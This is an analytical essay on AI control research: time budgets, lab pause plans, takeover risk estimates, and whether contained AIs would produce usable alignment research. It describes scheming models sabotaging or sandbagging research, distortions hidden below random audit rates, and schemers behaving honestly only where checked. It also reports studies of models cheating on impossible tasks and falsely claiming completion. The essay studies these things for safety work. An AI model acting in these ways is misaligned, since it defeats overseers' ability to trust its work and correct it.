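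At a speed-up of 3, the research in Redwood's example would take ten years and three months. A lab would therefore have to wait for much stronger AI or find a way to make AI better at safety work, unless it needed far less than 30 years of research.

The pace of progress affects how long the lab has. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Greenblatt told 80,000 Hours in 2025 that this horizon had doubled roughly every six months over the long run, and that he expected it to double every two to four months over the following year. In mid-2026, the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic estimated the doubling time at about four months.

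Suppose the horizon has to double twice for a model to go from transformatively useful to uncontrollable. That would take a year at the older rate but eight months at the newer one, and the speed-up needed would rise from 40 to 72. The two doublings are an invented figure, because a time horizon does not measure how well a model could evade its overseers. Redwood's estimate of six to twelve months already assumed that labs were going as fast as they could. The faster trend is therefore a reason to take the six-month figure seriously, but not to assume an even shorter gap.

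The assumed lead over other developers has proved less accurate. In May 2026, Edwards and Emberson estimated that open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to run, were about four months behind the best models. A lab with a four-month lead that spent three months on setup would have one month left for research, so it would need a 360-fold speed-up to finish the 30 years of work.

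The two figures measure slightly different things. Redwood's estimate of one to three years was the time until other developers created a large risk, and a developer whose model is four months behind the leader's may still lack the computing power to run huge numbers of copies. A leader could also keep its best model to itself so that rivals could not learn from it. Even so, four months is so far below one year that the 2024 estimate now looks optimistic. An agreement to hold back is also harder to reach when the followers include anyone who can download a model, because a few leading companies cannot settle the matter among themselves.

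### When capability research speeds up too

A lab that can use its AI for alignment research can also use it to build stronger AI. During the debate over Wentworth's essay, one critic argued that control would therefore do little to close the gap between alignment and capabilities research. If AI makes both ten times faster, alignment also falls behind ten times faster. The critic would have felt better about control if its advocates had said clearly that their strategy included some kind of pause in developing superintelligence.

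Speeding up capability and alignment research equally does not change which finishes first. Suppose that without AI, capability researchers need ten years to reach uncontrollable AI and alignment researchers need 30 years to make it safe. If AI makes both groups ten times faster, capability researchers need one year, and alignment researchers need three years plus three months of setup. The gap shrinks from 20 years to two years and three months, but the dangerous system still comes first. For alignment to finish first, a lab has to put more of its AI labour into alignment or slow its capability research, or alignment has to need less work than expected.

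The problem is worse if AI is better at capability research. Under Greenblatt's rough rule, a fifteenfold speed-up would cut the capability work to eight months, while the alignment work would still take a little over six years. Alignment would then take about nine times as long as capability, compared with three times without AI. This could happen even if the AI were perfectly honest. Another participant in these discussions worried that aligned AI of roughly human ability might still be much better at advancing AI than at the philosophical and political work needed to handle it safely.

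Shlegeris answered the critic by asking whether things would be even worse if the AIs could escape, sabotage code or deceive their users with impunity. If so, control adds value. He is right that a lab should contain such AIs if it is going to use them anyway. But a lab can have excellent safeguards and still run out of time, so his answer does not address the critic's main point.

A better reply starts from Shlegeris's own point that control is not a complete plan. Redwood Research's 2024 essay urged labs not to build wildly superhuman AI while weaker AI could still solve the critical problems, and said that this could take decades. It suggested that the public ask labs for this restraint and that governments might require it. It also proposed using the AIs to gain time, for example by having them assess risks in a way that others could check and design better ways to track computing power.

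The roadmap adds more examples, such as AI that searches for secret projects, or that monitors whether a country is keeping an agreement and reveals only the answer. A country might accept such a monitor even if it would refuse human inspectors. But *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* warns that AI may not be very useful for many ways of gaining time until it is well past the initial transformative level. A lab counting on this help would have to secure the first months of delay without it.

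Greenblatt also disputes how much research the plan needs. He thinks a promising goal is trustworthy AI that can replace people in safety work but is not superintelligent. That AI would then work on the harder problem. This could make W in the formula much smaller. If building such AI required ten years of research instead of 30, a lab with one year would need a speed-up of about 13 instead of 40.

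But the lab would still need time afterwards. Greenblatt said he would aim for more than three years between getting such trustworthy AI and having to build substantially superhuman AI to remain competitive. On that view, a lab that got its trustworthy AI after one year would want at least four years in total, longer than the lead Redwood Research expected in 2024. The extra time would have to come from governments or from AI-assisted efforts to gain it.

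### How much delay people will accept

*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, October 2025) ties the time available to how much companies and governments are willing to do. Plan A depends on strong international cooperation and provides ten years for safety work during a slow, controlled rise in AI capability. In Plan B, the US government secures one to three years. In Plan C, a leading company uses its lead of two to nine months and hands over to AI quickly, by methods that may be crude. In Plan D, the company gives little support, and a small internal team works with limited computing power. In Plan E, there is almost no dedicated effort, and the main task is to create the will for something better.

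Redwood's formula can be used to estimate roughly how much research each of these times would allow. The table shows this research in years of work at the speed of a lab without AI, assuming three months of setup.

| Plan | Time for safety work | Research done at 3 times the speed | Research done at 30 times the speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 years | about 29 years | about 290 years |
| B | 1 to 3 years | about 2 to 8 years | about 23 to 83 years |
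| C | 2 to 9 months | 0 to 1.5 years | 0 to 15 years |

If alignment needs 30 years of research, Plan C fails at either speed. Plan B works at the higher speed if the government can secure at least 15 months. Plan A nearly works even if AI speeds up safety research only threefold. A lab with the shortest lead under Plan C would have to prepare its safeguards in advance, because the lead would otherwise run out before they were ready.

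Greenblatt put the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. *The current bottleneck is political will*, a 2026 essay by the head of the think tank CeSIA, reports his estimate for Plan D as about 45%. The essay describes Plan D, which is roughly today's world, as perhaps ten people inside each company trying to put safety measures in place. It also reports that Greenblatt's newer estimate for Plan A, from July 2026, is about 19%. Moving from Plan D to Plan A would then cut the risk by about 58%, compared with about 84% under his original figures.

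These are one researcher's judgements, and the CeSIA essay calls them tentative. Besides more time, Plan A comes with far more safety work and a slower rise in capability, so the difference between 45% and 19% does not measure how much a few more years would help a company that otherwise behaved as it does now. The revision from 7% to 19% also nearly tripled the original figure. But Greenblatt still thinks ten years and strong cooperation would prevent more than half of the risk in Plan D.

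Plan C is the closest of the five to the original proposal, since a responsible company uses its lead to get safety research out of AI. The roadmap assumes a lead of one to twelve months. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* says that a takeover by misaligned AI is arguably the most likely outcome of Plan C, and that companies will probably act much less reasonably than the plan recommends.

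A company with a short lead also has to decide when to use it. If it stops increasing its models' general capability for six months when AI speeds up safety research threefold, it gets 18 months' worth of safety research. If it waits until the speed-up is thirtyfold, it gets 15 years' worth in the same six months. The roadmap therefore recommends that the company normally continue until its AI is capable enough to take over AI development and safety work, and then pause. The company should save part of its lead for after the handover, so it cannot use all of it for research under human control.

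Waiting to pause makes sense only if control works until then. Under the roadmap, the company accepts some extra risk of losing control early on in exchange for more time when the AI is most useful. If safeguards fail before the planned pause, the company will have saved its lead for a stage it cannot reach safely. A company with a large lead could pause earlier and still have time left, but the roadmap describes that as pretty unlikely in Plan C.

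American companies can sometimes slow down early without losing any of their lead. If a rival country advances mainly by stealing their models and methods, it will slow down when they do, so they could slow to the pace the rival could keep up on its own. Such theft would normally be a serious problem, because the leader's discoveries soon reach people who may not use them carefully.

A company could also let others overtake it. It would stop building stronger AI, put everything into safety, and offer the results to whoever is ahead, which the roadmap calls "self immolation". The company's own lead would no longer limit its time for research, but the research would still have to be ready before the new leader needed it, and the new leader would have to use it. Greenblatt and his co-author doubt that chief executives would agree to this, although they think it plausible that people will later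 see it as the right thing to have done.

Labs have shown some willingness to pause, but so far for much shorter periods than the calculation requires. OpenAI's pause in August 2026, for example, stopped one kind of training for two weeks. According to the CeSIA essay, Shlegeris now thinks about 40 known measures, none of which seems very hard, would probably remove much of the misalignment problem. But he has become far more pessimistic about how many of them AI companies will have the time or inclination to carry out.

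The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026, describes what Plan A might look like if the US and Chinese governments delayed superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project says the two governments' agreement would forbid rapid bursts of progress driven by automated AI research. It would also make the leading training centres publish their methods, which should speed up safety research elsewhere. Plan A therefore directly addresses the critic's objection by slowing capability research while letting alignment research continue.

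Its weakness is that it depends on a US–China agreement by 2029. Greenblatt's 2025 analysis suggested that safety researchers should work mainly on improving Plans C and D, where the people inside AI companies matter most. The CeSIA essay objects that this treats political will as fixed, and argues for much more effort to persuade the hundred to a thousand people whose beliefs will determine it. The formula partly supports this objection. If researchers have one year, a second year would reduce the speed-up they need from 40-fold to about 17-fold, so a government that secured that year would help the research as much as AI that worked more than twice as fast.

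## Whether a contained AI would produce usable alignment research

More time helps only if the AIs use it to produce sound research. A lab could contain its models perfectly for three years and still end up with nothing useful, or with a solution that it wrongly believed would work.

Research from a contained AI can fail in three ways. A scheming model might sabotage it, for instance by planting a flaw that makes a dangerous training method look safe. The model might also hold back good work it could have done, which researchers call sandbagging. And a model with no hidden aims might produce work that looks right but is wrong, which Wentworth called slop in *The Case Against AI Control Research*.

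In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith treats sabotage, sandbagging (withholding good work) and slop (work that is poor, but not deliberately so) separately, and no single remedy deals with all three. A lab that can reliably tell good research from bad can discard sabotaged work and slop, but it cannot recover good work that a model withheld. Establishing that its models are not scheming would rule out sabotage and sandbagging, though the lab would still have to find the slop.

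### Many small distortions

Most control research has dealt with a different danger. Shlegeris wrote in the comments on *The Case Against AI Control Research* that he and his colleagues had mostly studied how to stop scheming AIs from causing "concentrated catastrophes", because that problem is simpler for technical reasons. An escape is one such catastrophe, and if the lab notices even a failed attempt, it has a clear sign that something is badly wrong.

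A model can distort research without doing anything conspicuous, because each distortion can pass for an ordinary mistake. Suppose that 5% of a lab's 2,000 results contain honest errors, that a scheming model distorts a further 1%, and that the lab rechecks 200 of them. The lab would expect to find 12 errors instead of 10, a difference that chance alone often produces. The model would have distorted 20 results of its choosing, perhaps the ones the lab will use to decide how to train its next model.

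Safeguards against escape do little to stop a model from distorting its research. A lab can block the model's access to its own weights, but not to the research it has been assigned. Reviewing random samples of the model's actions helps only if reviewers can recognise a distortion when they see it.

The lab has more time to correct distorted research than it would have to stop an escape, because distorted research does harm only once the lab acts on it. Before relying on an important result, the lab can repeat the experiment or have a different model repeat it.

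Carlsmith thinks a lab must check for sabotage more strictly than for honest mistakes or simple cheating. A model that cheats only to get a good score has to pass the immediate review, while a saboteur can also plan to stay undetected long afterwards and can pass up chances to cheat that would expose it. Physicists and biologists have a good record of telling sound work from unsound, but they have rarely faced large numbers of researchers sabotaging their own results.

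Existing AI auditors find sabotage only some of the time. Redwood Research's *Research sabotage in ML codebases* tested three leading models as auditors of machine learning projects. Given one sabotaged project and one clean one, the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, would rate the sabotaged one as more suspicious about 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Gemini 3.1 Pro's first proposed fix addressed the sabotage in 42% of cases, and at least one of its first five did so in 53%.

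A lab can also examine the model instead of its work. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested whether a person working with an automated auditing agent could pick out models that Anthropic had trained to sabotage the company. The person and agent identified all three of these models and flagged neither of two harmless ones. But the saboteurs were not trained to hide what they were doing, so the result is little evidence that this method would catch a schemer, which would hide it.

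Sandbagging may be harder to detect than sabotage, as the 2025 study *CTRL-ALT-DECEIT* found for AI agents doing machine learning tasks. A reviewer might find the flaw in sabotaged work, but mediocre work may not contain one. If a lab can score the work, it can train the model to score higher, which should make holding back difficult. Under what Carlsmith calls the "no sandbagging on checkable tasks" hypothesis, models couldn't hold back on such work, but he treats this as an open question. Even if the hypothesis is true, a lab would be sure of a model's full effort only on research it could check.

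### Offering an AI a deal

A lab could give an unwilling AI a reason to help instead of trying to catch it. The lab would promise the AI something it values, such as resources to use later, in exchange for honest work or for admitting that its aims conflict with the lab's. Greenblatt wanted to make such deals for moral reasons, but they might also improve the research.

How much a lab must offer a scheming AI in a deal depends on what the AI could expect to get without one. Suppose the AI thinks it has a 5% chance of taking over, values a takeover at 100, and values getting caught at zero. It should then prefer any guaranteed reward it values above 5. If better safeguards cut its chance to 1%, a reward worth more than 1 is enough, so control reduces what the lab must offer. Distrust increases it. If the AI thinks there is only a 20% chance that the lab will keep its promise, the reward must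 be worth more than 25 when the chance of takeover is 5%, or more than 5 when it is 1%.

A lab would find it hard to convince a model that it will keep its side of a deal. Labs test their models in invented situations, and control partly relies on models not knowing which opportunities to misbehave are real, so a model has good reason to suspect that an offer is another test. The model cannot take the lab to court if the lab doesn't keep its promise. The people who made the promise may also have left, or lost control of the lab, by the time it is due. A lab could decide never to lie to its models about deals, but it would still have to convince them that it had kept to this policy.

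The lab would also need to know whether the AI had kept its side of the deal. If nobody can evaluate the AI's research, the lab can't tell whether it received the AI's best work or sabotage. Confessions are easier to check. A model that admits to holding back can prove it by doing better, and one that admits to planting a flaw can point to it. But a model that is eager to please might confess to aims it doesn't have, and a schemer might reveal a few flaws to protect the rest. Some AIs might also want things that no lab should give them. A deal therefore looks more useful for learning that a model is misaligned than for obtaining research that nobody can evaluate.

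### How a lab could believe a false solution

Even an AI with every reason to help may produce bad research. Wentworth thinks humanity's most typical route to disaster would involve slop and no scheming at all. The argument runs as follows:

1. A lab builds AI that can greatly speed up research, and its alignment team asks the AI how to align a superintelligence.
2. The AI gives an answer that looks fine at first glance but is wrong.
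3. Nobody can test the answer safely, because a real test would require building the superintelligence.
4. The team has to rely on its own judgement, but all its experience is with much weaker AI, so a plausible answer easily persuades it.
5. The lab builds a superintelligence using the answer, and by the time anyone discovers the mistake, it is too late.

Some obvious checks might not help. If researchers ask the AI to attack its own proposal, or to prove that it will work, they may get arguments that sound good but have fatal gaps. Wentworth argues that finding an argument that convinces a few particular people is much easier than solving the problem. A sycophantic AI, one that tells people what they want to hear, may produce clever arguments for the team's favourite ideas. Researchers could also establish that the AI isn't scheming and still have a wrong answer.

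Some versions of the story have more to do with the organisation than with the AI. The lab's leaders may want the alignment team only for appearances. Or the team may find a good solution, and the company may implement a simplified version that doesn't work.

In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute develop a similar argument in more detail. They imagine each generation of AI helping people estimate how likely the next is to be scheming, and argue that this estimate could be badly wrong even if none of the AIs doing the research is scheming.

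Their main concern is tasks that have no clear standard of success and that people judge in systematically flawed ways, such as deciding what a safety test shows. A lab cannot put a dangerous AI where it could do serious harm to see what happens, so it tests the AI in safer settings and has to judge how much the results reveal about how the AI would behave in real use.

Bowkis and colleagues expect errors in AI research to be harder to find than errors in human research. Training an AI on human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. An AI may also make mistakes that no person would make, so reviewers don't think to look for them, and it may produce so much work that reviewers have to hurry. In most sciences, later experiments eventually expose bad ideas, such as the nineteenth-century theory that light travels through an aether. If a lab wrongly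 trusts a superintelligence, it may not get the chance to discover its mistake through later experiments.

A lab can also reach a false conclusion from research with no individual mistakes if it treats related evidence as independent. Suppose it starts with even odds that its next model is a schemer, then gets ten reassuring papers, each result being twice as likely if the model is honest as if it is a schemer. If the papers are independent, the chance that the model is scheming falls to about 0.1%. But suppose all ten rest on the same theory of how models behave, and there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong and the papers would look just as reassuring if the model were a schemer. The chance of scheming is then about 9%, and ten more papers based on the same theory would hardly reduce it.

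Current models already misreport their work when a task is too hard. Bowkis and colleagues cite company tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed in 29% of samples to have completed one. Because the tasks were impossible, these figures don't show how often the models cheat in ordinary research. People can still catch many such errors fairly easily, and Bowkis and colleagues worry more about what happens as tasks become harder to verify.

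### What control takes responsibility for

Shlegeris replied in the comments on *The Case Against AI Control Research* that getting useful research out of scheming AIs is part of control, and that he hoped to work on it more. He regards doing the same with AIs that aren't scheming as a separate problem. He would like people to work on that too, but thinks it calls for somewhat different methods. On this division, control has to deal with sabotage and sandbagging but not slop.

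This answers the charge that control deals only with escapes and other sudden disasters, but it doesn't address Wentworth's scenario, because a lab could practise control perfectly and still build on a false solution. In practice, a check strict enough to find a flaw that a model has tried to hide should often find a careless one too. But it may miss an error that comes from an assumption the AI shares with its reviewers.

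The commenters also debated whether a schemer would hold back more on safety research than on capability research. If so, measures against sandbagging would help safety most. One commenter doubted that a schemer would treat the two differently, because a new superintelligence might destroy older AIs as readily as it would destroy people. An AI that couldn't align its successor with itself might therefore want to obstruct capability research too. According to another comment, capability research also has clearer measures of success, which may make sandbagging on it harder. So even if a schemer had equal reason to hold back on both, it could probably get away with it more easily in safety research.

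### Research that people can check

Carlsmith is more hopeful than Wentworth because he thinks people can check much of alignment research by experiment. He divides research into three kinds according to how people judge the results.

| Kind of research | How people judge it | Examples in alignment |
|---|---|---|
| "Number go up" | Whether a score improves | Making a model cheat less often |
| "Normal science" | Experiments, predictions and mathematics | Testing whether auditors can find a model's hidden objective |
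| "Conceptual research" | Thinking and arguing | Identifying new dangers, or assessing an overall safety strategy |

These categories don't depend on how much imagination the research takes. Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual advance, but Carlsmith would count it as normal science because physicists could test it with experiments and mathematics.

He expects experimental alignment research to be about as easy to evaluate as physics or biology. Researchers can look inside an AI model, change it and rerun the experiment at computer speed, which biologists can't do with an animal. AI companies also have commercial reasons to solve some of the same problems, since a model that flatters its users or cheats on tests is also bad at other work. However, a mistake in the case for a powerful AI's safety could do far more harm than a mistake in capability research, which may waste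 one training run.

Carlsmith worries more about conceptual research, because people still disagree about philosophy and politics far more than about physics. They even disagree about which existing alignment research is good. He assumes that building a safe superintelligence will take a lot of conceptual work. But a lab could first aim for AI that safely does every part of alignment research as well as the best human experts, and he is cautiously optimistic that this is possible without major conceptual advances that nobody can test. The lab would automate experimental research first, then use that research to find better ways of judging arguments.

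For example, a lab could keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data. It could then ask physicists from other fields to work out the same results with the model's help. If they succeeded, the lab would have some evidence that its methods let people get correct answers in a subject they can't judge unaided. The lab could also put subtle mistakes into philosophical arguments and test whether AI help lets people spot the ones they missed on their own.

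In another experiment, a lab would train a model on easy problems and then test it on harder ones that people can still check. If the model did well, the lab would have some reason to trust it on problems too hard for people to check. But a schemer could do honest work on everything people can check and sabotage the rest, so this experiment is informative only about models that aren't trying to mislead the lab.

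Carlsmith writes that the idea of getting alignment research from scheming AIs "should scare us". He thinks a lab heading that way should first look for another plan, such as slowing down. If it went ahead, it would need very strong ways of checking the AIs' work, and should try to reach the point where it could rule out scheming. He is more optimistic about getting experimental research from schemers than conceptual research. That suggests giving untrusted AI a smaller role than the original plan did, with contained models doing experiments and most conceptual work waiting for AI that the lab had better reason to trust.

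Critics doubt that good experiments would be enough. Bowkis and colleagues point out that even routine testing involves many judgements, such as which behaviour to look for and how to interpret what a model did. Wentworth doubts that most current alignment research would apply even to slightly different AI. He imagines a future model whose written reasoning is as long as the records of a simulated society. Nobody could read it all, and samples would mean little without their context. What the simulated people said might also be a poor guide to what the society did, just as a charity can discuss poverty often without reducing it.

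In the LessWrong discussion of *Can we safely automate alignment research*, a commenter objected more generally that companies can ultimately judge capability research by objective measures such as revenue, while people can judge alignment research only by their own fallible opinion. Capability research may therefore be inherently easier to automate, however hard people work on automating alignment research.

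Carlsmith's experiments would be worth running, though they could not settle these doubts. If AI help failed to improve people's judgement on questions with known answers, a lab would have strong reason not to rely on it for questions whose answers are unknown. Success would be weaker evidence, because the lab would still have to assume that the unanswered questions were similar to the ones tested.

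### Experiments on problems with a score

AI agents can already do useful alignment research when they have a good measure of success. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 to train small language models out of ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, sycophancy and power seeking. Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed training methods and shared their results. Each method got about 30 minutes of training on one high-end chip, and a separate program scored the resulting model.

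The score measured how much of the possible improvement a method achieved:

closed fraction = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

If a model scored 60% and now scores 80%, for example, the method has closed half of the gap. Each problem had three to five tests, and the agents had to raise the geometric mean of the fractions closed. That mean is zero if any fraction is zero, so an agent couldn't succeed by doing very well on one test and ignoring another. Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

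For all ten problems, the agents' highest-scoring method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen. Methods the researchers selected for further testing worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. When an automated auditor tried to provoke the bad behaviour in conversations of one, three and five turns, the trained models scored better than the untrained ones for almost every problem and conversation length. But when agents worked to improve their score on only one test, their gains didn't carry over. A lab would therefore need several good tests of the same problem, which may be hard to find if the problem is newly discovered.

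Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 human researchers who had worked in AI safety for an average of two and a half years. Each researcher had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and together they covered seven of the ten problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Starting agents from a human idea made no clear difference. Running the model cost about $4 an hour, while the researchers received $150 an hour.

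The comparison favours the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The agents could try a method, see its score and improve it, while the people had to submit an idea without testing it. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, and the best of many noisy scores tends to overstate how good the method is. The study still shows that a lab could search through promising methods faster than any human team could.

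In a further trial, Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8. This is closer to the control plan, since a lab would want its current models to help align stronger ones. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 solutions and raised the early Opus model's alignment score to 65%. The version Anthropic released after its full alignment training scored 72%. However, Sonnet 5 was optimizing for the same kind of audit that produced the score, and the audit covered only the ten known problems.

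Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, an agent had resubmitted the same method to try to get a higher score by chance. None of the 39 became a method that the study reported. However, the monitor could count only the cheating it detected, and the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection. A scheming AI researcher might hide its cheating better.

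### Experiments without a score

The same model did much worse when it had to decide for itself what would count as an answer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. One concerned the personalities that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when the data a model receives in use no longer resembles its training data.

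An agent running Opus 4.8 had six days to answer each question without access to the original paper. It had $3,000 to spend on the model and further money for experiments. One of the original paper's authors then graded the agent's work as a conference reviewer would. The reviewers rejected both of the agent's papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents did the engineering well. They surveyed the literature, fixed technical faults and ran hundreds of experiments with almost no human help. Most of the colleagues Kirgis et al. surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck. The agents' first hypotheses also resembled those of the original authors, but they tested these hypotheses on small or artificial datasets and gave up on them when the results were disappointing. One agent had planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents finished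 with more than half of their model budget unspent.

AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the human reviewers later raised, but the agents responded by adding warnings and narrowing their claims when they needed to start again with a better experiment. Both agents also gave too much weight to the most lenient AI reviewer, which had recommended accepting early drafts. In one paper, an agent concluded from a few failed signals that no such signal could work, which the human reviewer called "a huge leap".

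Kirgis and colleagues found no significant attempt by the agents to hide or misrepresent results, and the agents dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against them. The work was honest but failed because of poor judgement, so preventing scheming would not have improved it.

Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written them, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, they saw nearly all the same failures, so the failures probably weren't specific to one model or its tools. They plan to try stronger models.

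The human reviewers easily recognised the bad work, which is somewhat reassuring because slop of the kind Wentworth fears would have to look convincing. These papers were badly written, and their faults were plain to an expert. But each reviewer had already spent months on the same question, whereas a lab trying to align a superintelligence would have no reviewer who had already worked out the answer.

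### How far success with a score carries over

Opus 4.8 did the research in both studies, so a difference between models cannot explain why one set of results was so much better. But the standards were very different. Chen and colleagues asked whether a method improved a small model and beat an untested human idea, while Kirgis and colleagues asked whether a paper was good enough for a top conference. Chen's agents also had many attempts at each problem, whereas Kirgis's had to produce a finished paper. Comparing the results therefore probably exaggerates how much a score alone helps.

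There are still good reasons to think a score makes a large difference. An agent can use it to decide when to abandon a method, which the agents working without a score did badly. A lab can also use it to pick the best of many attempts, even if most are poor, whereas making more attempts that nobody can rank only gives reviewers more to read.

Methods that improved results on several tests of deception also improved results on an unseen test of deception. This doesn't show that an agent could discover a new form of misalignment or tell whether a test for it was any good. Chen and colleagues say that their results may not apply to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. They also didn't check whether the improvements would survive the extensive further training on other tasks that a model normally gets as its developer makes it more capable.

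They suggest turning more of alignment into problems that can be scored. For example, an AI could build a realistic test for a newly discovered failure from a few examples of it. Another could predict which failures the next model is likely to have, and researchers could score its predictions against what happened in earlier generations. This would help with failures that have already appeared in some form, but less with those that appear only in a much more capable system, because there would be no examples to build a test from and no record to check the predictions against.

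Some failures may also appear only after an AI has worked for days, so each trial would be long and expensive. By contrast, the agents could try hundreds of ideas because each needed only about half an hour of training. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment research will slow down as slow-to-appear failures become more important, while capability research continues to get quick feedback.

Somebody also has to decide whether a new test measures the right thing. People chose the tests for the ten problems and validated them before the agents started. Bowkis and colleagues expect AIs to take over this work eventually, and the AIs' tests may contain flaws that are harder for people to spot than those in human-made tests. All the research other AIs did to improve their scores on a flawed test would have the same flaw.

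## How the period of control is meant to end

Supporters and critics of AI control agree that it can only be temporary. In *GDM AI Control Roadmap*, Google DeepMind's July 2026 plan for guarding against its own models, Phuong, Jenner and colleagues do not expect control to be enough by itself or to last indefinitely. A lab that contains its models therefore needs to stop relying on control before they become capable enough to defeat the safeguards, and it needs the models' help to do so.

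In *How useful is “AI Control” as a framing on AI X-Risk?*, Greenblatt gave Habryka a list of possible exits:

- The lab aligns its early transformatively useful AIs so well that people can safely hand over to them.
- The AIs develop ways to control or align the more powerful AIs that come next.
- The lab and its government use the advantage the AIs give them to keep anyone from building more powerful AI for a long time.
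- People find a route that does not rely on AI, such as emulating human minds on computers or raising human intelligence biologically.

He added that every exit leaves some of the problem to whoever comes next. After a handover, for example, the AIs in charge would still have to align their own successors.

### What each exit requires

Handing power over to AIs requires the most trust in them. Greenblatt's standard is that it would be fine to give the AIs full power over the world, with no clear need for people to stay involved in the details. AIs could meet this standard by being good successors to humanity, or by being strongly "corrigible", meaning they reliably accept correction and shutdown. The contained AIs would have to develop a way to train such an AI and provide evidence that the training had worked.

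Controlling or aligning the next generation requires less, because those AIs must do extremely hard tasks without causing a catastrophe, but nobody has to trust them with the world. In the comments on *The Case Against AI Control Research*, Shlegeris said that control techniques probably reduce the risk even from "moderately superintelligent" models, a term he admitted was vague. A lab could try a new method on its existing models, but it would learn whether the method worked on stronger ones only after training them. It would then face the same problem again, with more dangerous AI and human overseers who had fallen further behind. A method that kept working however capable AI became would end this cycle, but Greenblatt considers that a harder goal.

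Greenblatt sometimes sums up the plan to block stronger AI as "human-ish-level AI and bombs go a long way". The contained AIs would first deliver much of what people wanted from more powerful systems, such as huge amounts of money, so fewer people would have a reason to build those systems. They would also help governments enforce a ban, and might produce clearer demonstrations of misalignment. One commenter on *The Case Against AI Control Research* thinks convincing evidence could change a lot, because few people yet believe that racing to superintelligence is dangerous. But developers who did believe it might each still think they could build superintelligence more safely than their rivals.

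Governments could tell more easily whether a ban was working than whether an alignment method was, because they would look for data centres and training runs, though they might miss a hidden project. But a ban would not end the need for control if the lab kept using models it could not trust. Greenblatt warned Habryka that safety through control requires continued vigilance. If the ban lasted for decades, the lab would have to stay vigilant for that long. The ban would also leave one company and its government with great power over everyone else.

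The routes that do not rely on AI also need the ban. Greenblatt thought that emulating minds or enhancing human intelligence would be very hard to speed up without extremely capable AI. Contained models would have to advance neuroscience or genetics by decades. People would have to check that work for sabotage, though they could test the results directly, for instance by comparing an emulated person's reasoning with the original's. The emulated or enhanced people would then have to solve alignment, and stronger AI would have to wait until they had.

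### What a handover would take

Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* describes the handover in detail and treats the other ways of ending the period of control as probably harder to achieve. In a full handover, AIs do virtually all the work of building their successors, dealing with outside threats and deciding strategy. People trust them with everything, and no remaining safeguard would stop them if they turned out to be seriously misaligned.

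In a partial handover, the lab gives up only some of its checks. It might trust AIs in fields where people cannot judge the work, while people do the rest and keep some weaker safeguards. Or it might let AIs run the research but keep strategic decisions for itself until later models have better judgement. The lab could not do this for long, because the AIs would soon spend most of their time waiting for people.

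Redwood Research would hand over to AIs that are only slightly more capable than the job requires, and preferably no more capable than top human experts. Smarter models are more likely to be schemers and are harder to oversee. Waiting for a smarter model would also save little time, because the months people need to prepare the handover would delay it more than the AIs' own work would.

After the handover, the AIs would have to keep accepting correction from people and make their successors better aligned than themselves. They would have to guard against rival AI projects and new biological weapons, gain time for safety work, and decide when to build something stronger. They would also have to stay trustworthy while doing work that might take people decades.

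Redwood Research suggests aiming for AIs with the skill and judgement of top human safety experts and about the integrity of a group of fairly virtuous researchers. It thinks judgement like that of Kokotajlo or Anthropic's Jared Kaplan would probably be good enough, even though the two disagree. Some people take the many disagreements among such experts as a sign that nobody knows what good judgement looks like here. Redwood Research mostly rejects this objection and points out that a human team would face the same disagreements.

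The AIs would not have to be perfect at first. Redwood Research hopes for a "Basin of Good Deference", a starting point good enough that each generation of AIs makes the next wiser and better aligned. It is fairly confident that something like this exists but does not know how hard it is to reach. It guesses that if the handover starts well, the AIs have a better than 90% chance of managing the risks with a small or moderate lead over rivals, perhaps a month, though it puts a question mark after the 90%. Much of the difficulty is in making the handover start well.

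### The evidence for a handover

A lab can use control without knowing what its models intend, but it needs to know before a full handover. Redwood Research's proposed tests all assume that the lab has already ruled out scheming by some other means. Years of safe, useful work under control would not rule it out, since a patient schemer could have done the same work.

If the lab could rule out scheming, it could learn something from how its AIs behaved. It could give them research problems in a field better understood than alignment, or small but real safety projects. It could set them exams, for example asking them to reproduce safety organisations' unpublished findings. It could also put them in situations where misbehaving would benefit them, and see what they did.

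The lab would then have to judge whether good behaviour carries over to work that nobody can check. It could train several models under supervision of different quality, then compare their behaviour using the best supervision available. If behaviour gets much worse as supervision weakens, the lab should expect bad behaviour on tasks too hard for even its best supervisors to check.

A lab could also run a long trial. If the AIs were going to work for five months after the handover at 50 times human speed, a one-month trial would cover about four years of human work. The lab would then have to assume only that good behaviour would last five times as long as the trial. But Redwood Research points out that in some fields, such as philosophy, people might need many months or even years to check a project of that size, so a lab in a hurry could run the trial but would not have time to check the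 results.

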